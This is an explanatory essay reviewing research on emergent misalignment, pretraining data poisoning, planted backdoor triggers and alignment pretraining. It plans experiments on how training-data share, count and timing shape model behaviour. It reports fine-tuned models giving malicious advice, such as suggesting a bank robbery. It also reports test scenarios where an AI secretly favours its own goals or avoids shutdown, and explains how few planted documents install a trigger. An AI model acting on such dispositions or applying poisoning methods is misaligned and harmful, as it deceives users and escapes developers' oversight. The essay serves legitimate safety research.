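Emergent misalignment is the clearest example of a narrow dataset bringing out much broader behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly, although none of the training advice was about robbing banks. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of question had no such effect, so the wrongness of the answers mattered, and neither the subject nor fine-tuning itself was responsible.

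Wang and colleagues attribute this to characters that the model learned in pretraining. Giving bad advice fits a malicious or sarcastic character, so gradient descent can lower the loss by strengthening an existing character, which also brings out its other habits. They searched GPT-4o's activations for directions that became more active after fine-tuning. The direction with the largest effect on misalignment was a "toxic persona", which was most active on quotations from morally dubious people. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

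Broad misalignment also appeared in reinforcement learning experiments, where the model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers. Such a score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

The misalignment also went away easily. The model had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, in batches of four, cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, cut them to 0.5% in as many steps, and the paper's summary reports full suppression with 200 samples. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The broad malice had been partly separated from the narrow coding habit,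 as one would expect if the original fine-tuning had brought out the malice and taught the habit.

Training on harmless data can suppress misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models trained on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests, but became misaligned again when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks. Mixing the harmless data in from the start had a similar result. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to write them as Python strings.

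The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes of which 20% were poisonous, and every poisonous recipe contained fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A model that no longer shows a broad behaviour on the standard test can therefore still show it in response to a cue.

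*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the account based on characters. Li, Dai and colleagues found that they could predict which prompts would draw evil answers from how close the prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also report that the format of the training data changes the effect considerably, and that no single direction of misalignment carries over from one fine-tuned model to another.

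If the comments strengthened a considerate character, the pilot's effect should appear in many unrelated situations. If distance from the training documents matters most, the effect should fade as questions become less like the 300 stories. The team can check this by ordering its test questions by similarity to those documents. Either way, the outcome depends on representations the model already had, whereas a pretraining run that included the comments would form its own.

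### When a narrow pilot does carry over

Some narrow experiments support wider conclusions because a theory explains the result. *Narrow finetuning is different* gives the example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that don't appear to contain it, such as a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The research includes a theoretical argument that the effect should persist in other training settings under specific conditions. With such an argument, a team can check whether the full run meets the conditions instead of assuming that it resembles the pilot. The invented team has only an observed gain and a plausible explanation for it.

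Developers also sometimes use narrow fine-tuning in practice. Companies let customers fine-tune models on a single kind of data, so a pilot on such data tests the real procedure. Even the post-training of a leading model is much narrower than pretraining. One reader of the essay argued that every method except pretraining on web text is narrow, and that salience, drift and fragility all appear in commercial models. Another replied that researchers' fine-tuning sets are even narrower.

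This last point seems right, so the risk depends on where the team plans to use its comments. If it wanted to add them to post-training, a pilot with some ordinary conversations mixed in would be a reasonable approximation. Pretraining differs from a small fine-tuning pilot about as much as any training stage could.

### Five tests

The team can learn more about what its pilot did by running tests that require no pretraining. Each test takes at most a few extra fine-tuning runs and needs the same control and repeated seeds as the original comparison.

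The team fine-tunes the base model on 300 documents unrelated to conduct, such as worked coding problems of the same length, and asks it the usual questions. If this model also scores about 62%, the content of the comments probably wasn't responsible for the higher score, as with many habits in the Olmo 3 study. A score near the control's 55% rules out only the possibility that fine-tuning on unrelated data is enough to trigger the behaviour. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the content of the examples clearly mattered, but the broad effect still seems to have come from what the model already contained.

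To test prompting alone, the team leaves the weights untouched and puts two or three commented stories in front of each question. Chen and colleagues report that a prompt with a few examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter base model's average harmfulness score from 3.84 to 1.29, close to the chat model's 1.00, while fine-tuning on LIMA's data raised it to 4.63. If a prompt reproduces the pilot's gain, the base model could already do what the test measures. If it doesn't, the model may still have had the ability, since prompts are a weak way of bringing out some abilities. In the comparisons by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, prompts gave modest gains at very short program lengths, and higher scores required training examples or adapter weights.

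Another test mixes generic text into the fine-tuning data. The team keeps its 300 commented documents and adds 300, then 600, ordinary ones. The controls get the same additions to keep the number of training steps equal. The ordinary documents reduce the pressure on the model to lean towards one subject all the time. If the gain survives and the stray remarks about harm disappear from the recipes, the result is a better candidate for pretraining than the original one. The commented share is still at least a third, far above the 1% planned for the corpus, so the test can't show what happens at realistic doses. Some of the test questions should also resemble the commented documents, because Dubiński and colleagues found that when other data dilute a behaviour, it can end up appearing only in such contexts.

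**Further benign training.** The team trains the finished pilot model on 200 ordinary examples, then on several thousand. This also gives a crude preview of post-training. If the gain vanishes within the first 200 examples, the pilot probably made a shallow change. Jain and colleagues' work suggests following this with brief retraining on a few commented documents. If the gain returns much faster than it first appeared, the later training had hidden it without erasing it. That would be a reason to test for the gain with cues from the original documents before concluding that it is gone.

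The team can run the same pilot on an early checkpoint, since developers of some open models publish weights from several points in pretraining. If the comments work only on the late model, they depend on abilities it learned from the text in between. The Olmo 3 researchers ran a version of this test on the model from before midtraining. It showed some of the assistant behaviour they were looking for on only 0.6% of attempts, compared with 14.5% for the midtrained model, and needed four times as much fine-tuning to act as a coherent assistant. Training it on a single kind of data also reproduced less of the full set of habits.

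An early model is worse at nearly everything, so the team must check that it understands the questions. If its written answers are gibberish, the team may still be able to measure the probability it assigns to a considerate continuation. A gain at the early checkpoint would be the most encouraging of the five results, because it would show that the comments can work on a less developed model.

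## Share or count: what happens when examples are diluted in a full corpus

Even in the mixed version of the pilot, comments made up at least a third of the training data. In the full run, their share would fall to about 1%, roughly the share of synthetic documents in the runs by Tice and colleagues, but their number would rise from 300 to 11 million.

If the effect depends on the count, 300 comments would produce about the same gain in a corpus of 550 billion tokens as they did alone, and 11 million would be far more than the team needs. If it depends on the share, 300 comments would do nothing. At a 1% share, the team would get some fraction of the pilot's gain, and doubling the length of the run wouldn't change it much. If the share has to pass a threshold, 1% might give nearly the full effect or none, and if it gave none, training for longer at that share wouldn't help.

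Experiments support all three answers, partly because they measured different kinds of behaviour.

### The case for count

The best evidence that count matters more than share comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The larger models trained on proportionally more ordinary text.

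The trigger worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this 22-fold difference in share had almost no effect on the result.

Larger models learn more from each example, so the growth in model size might have hidden a weakening effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by training the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which again made little difference. They also taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen.

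Fine-tuning gave the same result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in each case the language switch passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 planted examples. They fitted a formula to these runs in which the number needed grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it barely grows at all, but they warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

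The number of examples needed depends on the training setup, however. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90. Packing more planted examples into each batch also raised the number needed during pretraining. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on such examples. If they are right, the invented pilot uses its 300 documents inefficiently, because it takes only 19 steps on them. The same documents scattered through a large corpus would contribute to nearly 300 separate steps.

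### Why a trigger can resist dilution

Next-token training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, and those frequencies depend on context. Gibberish always follows the trigger phrase in the planted documents. No other document contains the phrase, so the frequency stays at 100% however large the corpus becomes, and ordinary documents do little to make the model unlearn the response. Each planted document strengthens the response slightly, and the total effect depends mostly on how many there are.

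The invented comments have to compete with much more text than the trigger response does. A web corpus is full of stories about landlords and nurses that end without a comment, or with a callous one. Suppose one document in ten describes somebody's conduct, and one in a hundred does so with a comment attached. A comment then follows a tenth of the relevant stories, and a well-trained model would assign one a probability of about 10%. Doubling the whole corpus would double the number of comments but leave that probability unchanged. It is less clear that a general habit of noticing harm would follow the same arithmetic.

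A small experiment in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) shuffled together two sets of examples that followed conflicting conventions. When the sets were equal in size, the second convention accounted for 45% of the model's behaviour. When the first set was twice as large, that fell to 31%. If behaviour had matched share exactly, the figures would have been 50% and 33%. The minority convention also needed a minimum number of examples. The model's score on it was 0.21 after 720 examples, 0.05 after 468 and zero after 234, so even a behaviour that tracks share can fail for lack of examples.

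There are other reasons not to apply the 250-document result to the comments. Both trigger responses are very simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. K2-Horizon's 7B run used 22 trillion tokens, while their largest corpus had 260 billion, so 250 documents would be about 85 times more dilute in the K2-Horizon run. They also don't claim that the response would survive realistic post-training. In their small test, 50 to 100 corrective examples weakened it considerably in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

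### Where the share matters

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) held the count of each inserted text fixed and changed the size of the corpus. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating individual texts up to 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each corpus. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and models trained on the larger corpus memorised it less well.

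This result probably differs from the poisoning result because all 250 planted documents taught one association, whereas a model has to memorise each biography separately. The larger corpus also put about five times as much other text between repetitions, which gave the model more opportunity to forget.

Side effects on general ability can follow the share too. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known fraction ε of the pretraining data and compared each model with a clean twin. Their measure was the relative increase, Δ, in perplexity on clean text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.) The results roughly followed a power law:

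Δ ≈ C × ε^a

In the actual runs, the exponent a was not a whole number, and it drifted with model size and training time. One would expect it to be 2, because a small amount of corruption ε shifts the best weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the loss rises with the square of the distance. A tenth of the corruption would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues argue that the observed exponents require something less smooth, such as data in which rare examples carry much of the information.

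Well-made comments could make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, even though they are not corruption. The team should measure benefit and damage separately, because the benefit could depend on the number of comments and the damage on their share of the corpus. Because the exponent drifts, damage measured in one small model is a poor guide to damage in a larger one.

### The case for a threshold

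In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on mixtures of web text and invented biographies, usually for 32 billion tokens. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The researchers then tested whether the models could complete these facts.

A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies scored 0.4%, no better than guessing, when biographies made up 20% of the data. It scored 0.8% at a share of 25%, 7% at 30%, 28% at 35% and 58% at 45%. These scores are averages over three seeds. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies to learn stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. When the share was fixed and model size varied instead, small models learned almost nothing, and the score rose abruptly above some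 size.

Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter run at a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, but the model still scored close to zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Halving the share from 80% to 40% roughly doubled the training needed, as it would if count alone mattered, but below 40% the required training grew much faster.

The explanation Gu and colleagues offer is that the two kinds of data compete for the model's limited capacity. Suppose a model can store M bits of information. Training minimises

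r × (loss on biographies) + (1 − r) × (loss on web text)

where r is the biographies' share. The best use of each bit is wherever it lowers this total most. A bit spent on biographies has a constant value, because every fact comes up equally often:

value of a bit on biographies = r × p

Here p is how often any one fact comes up within the biography data. Bits spent on web text have diminishing returns, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. If the web loss falls with capacity as C + A × M^(−α), then

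value of a bit on web text = (1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1)

In a small model, every bit is worth more on web text, so the biographies get nothing. As the model grows, the value of another bit on web text falls until it drops below r × p. From that point, the best use of extra capacity is to store biographies until it has stored them all. The switch happens where the two values are equal:

r ÷ (1 − r) × p = A × α × M^(−α−1)

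This can happen even when the model has enough capacity. Judging by the chance scores, the four attributes other than birth date carry about 30 bits per person, or about 10 million bits for 320,000 people. Earlier work that Gu and colleagues cite found that models can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the 70-million-parameter model would have room for about 140 million bits.

For small shares, the formula implies that the threshold falls as the model grows, in proportion to M^(−α−1). Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the web loss, so doubling the model's size should cut the threshold to about 41% of its previous value. In a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.152 instead of the predicted 1.283, so doubling the size would cut the threshold to 45%.

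The agreement is good, but the two main experiments show why I would check the formula before using it to plan a run.

The larger model had 5.9 times as many parameters and four times as many biographies to learn. If the smaller model's threshold was a share of 0.3, the larger one's should in theory have been between about 0.15 and 0.2. It was between 0.3 and 0.4. The theory assumes a fully trained model, which may partly explain the difference.

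A numerical case shows how narrow the boundary can be. Take the 410-million-parameter model with biographies at 20% of the data. Over 32 billion tokens, the biographies get 6.4 billion, whatever their number. With fewer people in the set, the model sees each of them more often:

| Biographies in the set | Training tokens per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 5,000 | 0.42% |
| 800,000 | 8,000 | 1.22% |
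| 720,000 | about 8,900 | 39.8% |

Cutting the number of biographies from 800,000 to 720,000 gave each remaining person only 11% more exposure, yet accuracy rose from almost zero to 39.8% (chance is 0.44%). The biographies' total share and token count stayed the same, so the frequency of each individual fact must have mattered. Gu and colleagues could not repeat most of their runs with new seeds, so the exact position of the jump is uncertain.

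The 30% thresholds come from very small models learning hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts, so they are less alarming than they look for a team that plans to use 1%. The invented comments would all exercise the same habit. A trigger response is an even more favourable case, since it takes little capacity to store and greatly improves predictions whenever the trigger appears. That may be why 250 documents can clear a threshold that millions of biographies can't. Still, thresholds are not confined to memorised facts. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when models learned a general procedure, calculating the slope of a line.

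The cause is also in dispute. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) attributes the threshold to the speed of learning. In this account, below a critical concentration in the data at each step, learning is too slow for any practical amount of training to be enough. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) builds on the capacity account and reports that models of different sizes did not divide their capacity between mathematics and knowledge in fixed proportions. In both accounts, a team below the threshold has to change the mixture, because training longer won't help.

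### Planted data and model size

More complex behaviour seems to need more than 250 documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents in a pretraining corpus and followed the effect through ordinary post-training. Their models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were all trained on the same number of tokens, with the same small share of planted text.

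The effect grew with each increase in model size. Since the count and share of planted documents stayed fixed, the larger models must have retained or used them better. Documents that stated the behaviour in prose usually had a much stronger effect than documents that demonstrated it. The effect was weak straight after pretraining and appeared after supervised fine-tuning, once the model had learned the format of the test. Preference training left it essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning sometimes reduced it slightly.

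At lower shares the effect weakened sharply. Only a trace remained, even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues had needed. Hu and colleagues ran these lower shares with a single seed, and the effect did not fall steadily, so the results don't show whether there is a threshold. The corpus size also stayed the same, so count and share fell together.

The invented comments state a judgment, which is mildly encouraging, but a response to a trigger is very different from a general habit. The effect grew with model size, which suggests that a weak result in a small model does not rule out a stronger one in a large model. A team that tests only the base model could miss an effect that appears after supervised fine-tuning.

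### A count-by-share grid

To find out which rule its own comments follow, the team has to vary count and share independently. It can take a partly trained 7B model and continue pretraining on ordinary text with commented documents scattered through it. Each commented document has 500 tokens and appears once, so

total tokens = number of documents × 500 ÷ share

| Commented documents | 10% share | 1% share | 0.1% share |
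|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5 million tokens | 15 million | 150 million |
| 3,000 | 15 million | 150 million | 1.5 billion |
| 30,000 | 150 million | 1.5 billion | 15 billion |

Every cell needs a matched control of the same length. The learning rate and batch size should stay constant across the grid. The poisoning experiments showed that the learning rate can change how many documents it takes to poison a model, and a constant batch size ensures that a given share always puts about the same number of commented documents into each step. At the speed of the runs by Tice and colleagues, the eight shorter cells would take about 130 H100-hours, or about 1,300 with controls and five seeds, which is 6% of one of their full runs. The 15-billion-token cell alone would take about 550 hours per run, so the team should run it only if results from the other cells justify it.

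The four cells below are enough to show the main patterns. The numbers are invented gains over the control, in points:

| What the effect depends on | 300 at 10% | 300 at 0.1% | 3,000 at 10% | 3,000 at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Share | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Count, but only above a threshold share | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

If the effect depends on count, the gain stays the same along each row of the grid and rises down each column. If it depends on share, the gain stays the same down each column and changes along each row. A threshold is harder to recognise, because a noisy test can't reliably distinguish a gain of 0 from a gain of 1. The team can add shares of 0.3% and 0.5% to see whether the gain fades gradually or drops suddenly, and then run the expensive cell, 30,000 documents at 0.1%. If that cell still shows no gain while 300 documents at 10% have a clear effect,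 count alone can't explain the result.

Real results will probably fall between these patterns. A useful summary is the number of documents needed at each share for a given gain, say 5 points. If that number doubles each time the share falls tenfold, dilution makes each document less effective, but a large corpus can easily supply the extra documents. A hundredfold rise would be a serious problem for the team.

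With five seeds and 300 questions, the standard error is about 3.4 points, which is too large to distinguish 3 from 7 in a single pair of cells. The team should therefore look for patterns across whole rows and columns. It should also repeat the test after a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

The grid can't separate the effect of share from the effect of run length. With a fixed number of documents, a lower share always means more ordinary text, and so more time for the model to forget them. The three cells with 150 million tokens help a little because their runs are equally long, so a larger gain at the higher doses can't be due to a shorter run. But count and share rise together across these cells, so the team still needs the rest of the grid to tell which of the two matters.

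Repetition needs its own test, because filling 1% of a 550-billion-token run with the original 300 documents would mean showing each one about 37,000 times. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports harm from much milder repetition in models pretrained on general text mixed with a limited collection of music text. With less than 30 billion training tokens, a 10% share of music text worked best. By about 50 billion tokens, the models at that share had begun to overfit, and at 200 billion, shares of 2% to 5% worked best. The team can compare 30,000 different comments with 300 comments shown 100 times each, at the same share. If the varied set does much better, the team will have to generate new comments for the full run, and those will contain any faults that the comment-writing model repeats.

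If the grid points to a threshold above 1%, the team can raise the share or make each lesson more frequent within the same share. Gu and colleagues took the second approach with real Wikipedia biographies, adding very short restatements of the key facts. Biographies stayed at 10% of the training data, but the model learned 20 times as many facts when the restatements came to 30% of the original biographies' length. The invented team could make its lessons more frequent by covering fewer kinds of conduct at first, or by cutting each comment down to the sentence about who gets hurt.

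## When in training the data arrive

The count-by-share grid adds every commented document to the same partly trained model, so it can't show whether the comments would work better earlier or later. In a full run, the team could spread the commented documents throughout pretraining, save them for midtraining, or add them just before post-training.

By midtraining, the network has learned what tenants and deposits are, so it can learn more about blame from a comment than it could at the start of the run. An early comment is also followed by hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text. Training on that text might gradually erase what the network learned from the comment, or the network might build on it as it learns more.

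The size of the gradient steps also changes. In the runs by Tice and colleagues, the learning rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.000012 over pretraining, then restarted at 0.000225 for midtraining. All else being equal, a document near the start of midtraining moved the weights about 19 times as far as one at the end of pretraining.

What post-training then does to the effect can depend on how clearly the base model already represents the behaviour in question.

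### Specialised data before fine-tuning

The study that found limited music text overfits when it fills 10% of a long run also tested whether such data should be saved for fine-tuning. The researchers used three datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, using either general text alone or general text mixed with up to 5% from one of the datasets. Then they fine-tuned every model on the specialised dataset until its loss on held-out examples stopped falling.

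Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These differences are small, but making them up in other ways can take a lot of extra training. With music text in the mix, about 114 billion tokens of pretraining matched the result of 200 billion tokens of general text.

The models with early exposure also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning, probably because they started closer to the target and had to change less. One of them had trained on the music data more than 33 times during pretraining, yet it overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model that had not trained on the data before. The ordinary text in every batch seems to have kept the model from memorising the music.

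Early exposure helped most when the general corpus contained little similar text, and smaller datasets worked better when added later in pretraining. The web already contains many stories about bad landlords, so this experiment is only modest evidence that the invented team should start early. The experiment also measured how well models predict specialised text, whereas the team wants to change how a model behaves.

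### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues did measure behaviour, in the experiment closest to the team's plan. Web text contains a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model prompted to act as an AI assistant might draw on those descriptions. Tice and colleagues call this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment", and they use "alignment pretraining" for the study of how pretraining data shape such tendencies.

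A language model wrote 4,174 test questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one example, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

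For 2,671 of the questions, they also generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, ranging from news articles to film plots. In one set the AI takes the aligned action, and in the other it takes the misaligned one. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends to new situations.

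The 6.9-billion-parameter models differed only in their training data. The baseline used ordinary data for both pretraining and midtraining. For another model, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, and about 9% of the pretraining data had to be replaced. Two more models trained on ordinary data plus documents about AIs, which were aligned in one model's documents and misaligned in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.

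Before post-training, the baseline chose the misaligned action on 45% of the matched questions. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about aligned AIs reduced it to 9%. On the unmatched questions, the rate fell from 40% to 22% with filtering and to 6% with the documents about aligned AIs. Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate to 51% on the matched questions but left it at 40% on the unmatched ones.

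Random guessing between two options gives 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model's dispositions had become slightly worse, or only that its answers had become less consistent. Random guessing can't explain a rate of 9%.

Even so, the benefit may be fairly narrow. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues found that midtraining on stories with kind and steadfast AI characters, such as a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well than midtraining on documents about the kinds of situation in the test. The documents about aligned AIs also made little difference to scores on tests of general personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. By analogy, comments on landlords and nurses might improve a model's judgment of similar conflicts without making it more considerate in general.

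### The same documents at later stages

To study timing, Tice and colleagues trained further versions with the documents added only late in training. Some started from the baseline's pretrained weights, and the documents were added during midtraining. Others went through ordinary midtraining, then trained on another billion tokens, half of them from the new documents. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

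These are the rates of misaligned choices on the matched questions:

| Documents added | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| None, and AI discussion filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
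| Aligned AIs, after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned AIs, after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

In the base models, the documents had larger effects in both directions when they came later in training. The cleanest comparison is between the "throughout" and "midtraining only" versions, which used the same midtraining data. The "throughout" versions had also trained on an extra 5 billion tokens of the documents during pretraining, but they moved less from the baseline. With documents about misaligned AIs, the rate reached 50.8% in the "throughout" version and 67.2% in the "midtraining only" version.

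The versions trained on the documents after midtraining are harder to interpret. They used about 500 million tokens of the documents, as many as the midtraining-only versions, but the documents made up 50% of the training data instead of 1%. Their stronger effect could come from the later timing, the higher share, or both.

Post-training changed the ranking of the three models trained on documents about aligned AIs. The model that had the documents throughout now did best, at 13.2%. The one that had them after midtraining rose from 0.9% as a base model to 15.2%, and the midtraining-only model rose from 6.0% to 24.2%. All three still scored well below the baseline, which supports the paper's view that late insertion is an efficient option, since it used a tenth of the documents or less. But the base models' scores poorly predicted how much of the effect would remain after post-training.

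Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to a mismatch in subject. The documents were about deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic material. The invented team could have the same problem if its post-training data include nothing about who gets hurt.

### A harmful-looking intervention that helped

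The most unexpected result was that, after post-training, the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline (26.9% against 34.9%). It even did better than the model trained on filtered data. This held under all four system prompts and on both sets of questions. When the documents appeared only in midtraining or afterwards, the post-trained models remained about 10 points worse than the baseline.

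A team that looked only at the base models would have rejected these documents as slightly harmful at best. A pilot would have been even more misleading, because fine-tuning a finished base model on the documents most resembles adding them after midtraining, which gave the worst score.

Tice and colleagues offer the explanation that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They take the idea from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Base models trained on more of these posts produced more toxic text.

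Li and colleagues then steered the models to make their text less toxic. They identified directions in the activations that corresponded to toxicity and shifted the activations along those directions as the models generated text. After steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none, but toxicity rose again when the amount was too large.

They suspect that the reason is crowding. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share directions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as

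E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If E_i is 0, a developer can turn one concept down without touching the others. If it is close to 1, turning that concept down also changes another by nearly as much. In a toy network that had to represent 12 sequences in 4 dimensions, a rare sequence became less entangled when the researchers supplied more examples of it. In the real models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the activations more accurately when pretraining had included 4chan.

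The same could be true of misaligned behaviour. A model that has trained on billions of tokens about AIs choosing between good and bad actions may represent the difference clearly, so that post-training only has to favour the good actions. But the evidence is indirect, because Li and colleagues tested the idea with steering and prompting, whereas the models in the alignment experiment went through fine-tuning and preference training. Li and colleagues also mixed in the toxic text from the beginning and never compared adding it early with adding it late. In the alignment experiment, the "throughout" model trained on about 11 times as many tokens of the documents as the late versions, so the amount might matter more than the timing.

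The model whose training data included documents about misaligned AIs throughout improved substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining. This complicates the account, because post-training had not begun and the share of those documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their set-up to explain this. Midtraining also introduced a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer such questions.

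The test format could also contribute to the reversal. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% whatever its tendencies, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. They report that this position bias was modest but largest in the baseline. If training on the documents made a model better at telling the two actions apart, it could score better than the baseline partly because it relied less on position.

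Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. Their error bars, mostly 1 or 2 points, reflect variation in prompt wording but not in random seed. The reversal is much larger than those error bars and appears on both question sets, so it is hard to dismiss, but seeing it again in a second training run would be stronger evidence. The models were also too weak for agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. It remains open whether the reversal would occur in another team's runs, or in a model that has to act instead of choosing between two descriptions.

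People also disagree about whether documents like these could influence far more capable systems. One critic objected that a story about an AI behaving well fits an honest AI and a patient impostor equally well, so training on it can't favour one over the other. A supporter of the method replied that the stories could follow an AI for years after its release as it passes up many opportunities to betray people, which would make it less and less plausible that the AI is an impostor. The two-option questions can't settle this, because an impostor would give the same answers as an honest AI.

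### The cost to other abilities

On seven ability benchmarks, the post-trained baseline averaged 49%. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs throughout averaged 45%, and the two that received them later in training averaged 47%. The model that had the documents throughout lost 11 points on both easy science questions and physical common sense. When Tice and colleagues added the same documents to filtered data, those two scores stayed about the same, but the school mathematics score fell by 11 points. Because each mixture was run only once and the losses appeared on different tests, they may be largely noise, but a real loss of a few points is also possible.

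### Resistance to further training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to expect pretraining effects to last longer than fine-tuning effects. It describes a tendency, called elasticity, for aligned models to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them.

The theory treats a language model as a compressor, which needs fewer bits to store a text when it predicts that text well. The smaller a dataset is, the more a disturbance changes how well the model compresses it, so compression worsens far more for the small alignment dataset than for the huge pretraining corpus. In the experiments, elasticity grew stronger with larger models and more pretraining data, but cost prevented a systematic test across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

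If this is right, a model would tend to return to what it learned from comments spread through pretraining, and to lose what it learned from comments added once it was finished. A fine-tuning pilot could then make the idea look more fragile than it is.

Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity by training their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models kept roughly the same rates of misaligned choices, so the benefit of the documents about aligned AIs survived. But under elasticity, the other models should have drifted back towards their base-model rates. They didn't, so the result doesn't show that elasticity protected the benefit.

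A smaller study had a less encouraging result. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used LoRA to train one copy of an 8-billion-parameter assistant on roughly 3,000 synthetic documents that associated concern for animals with good outcomes, and another copy on a similar number of questions and answers with the same outlook. On 26 test questions about animal welfare, which another language model graded, the document-trained copy scored 77% and the other 40%.

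Next, they trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the document-trained model's lead had shrunk to six points (48% against 42%). After 5,000 examples, the scores were not meaningfully different, at 52.2% and 51.7%.

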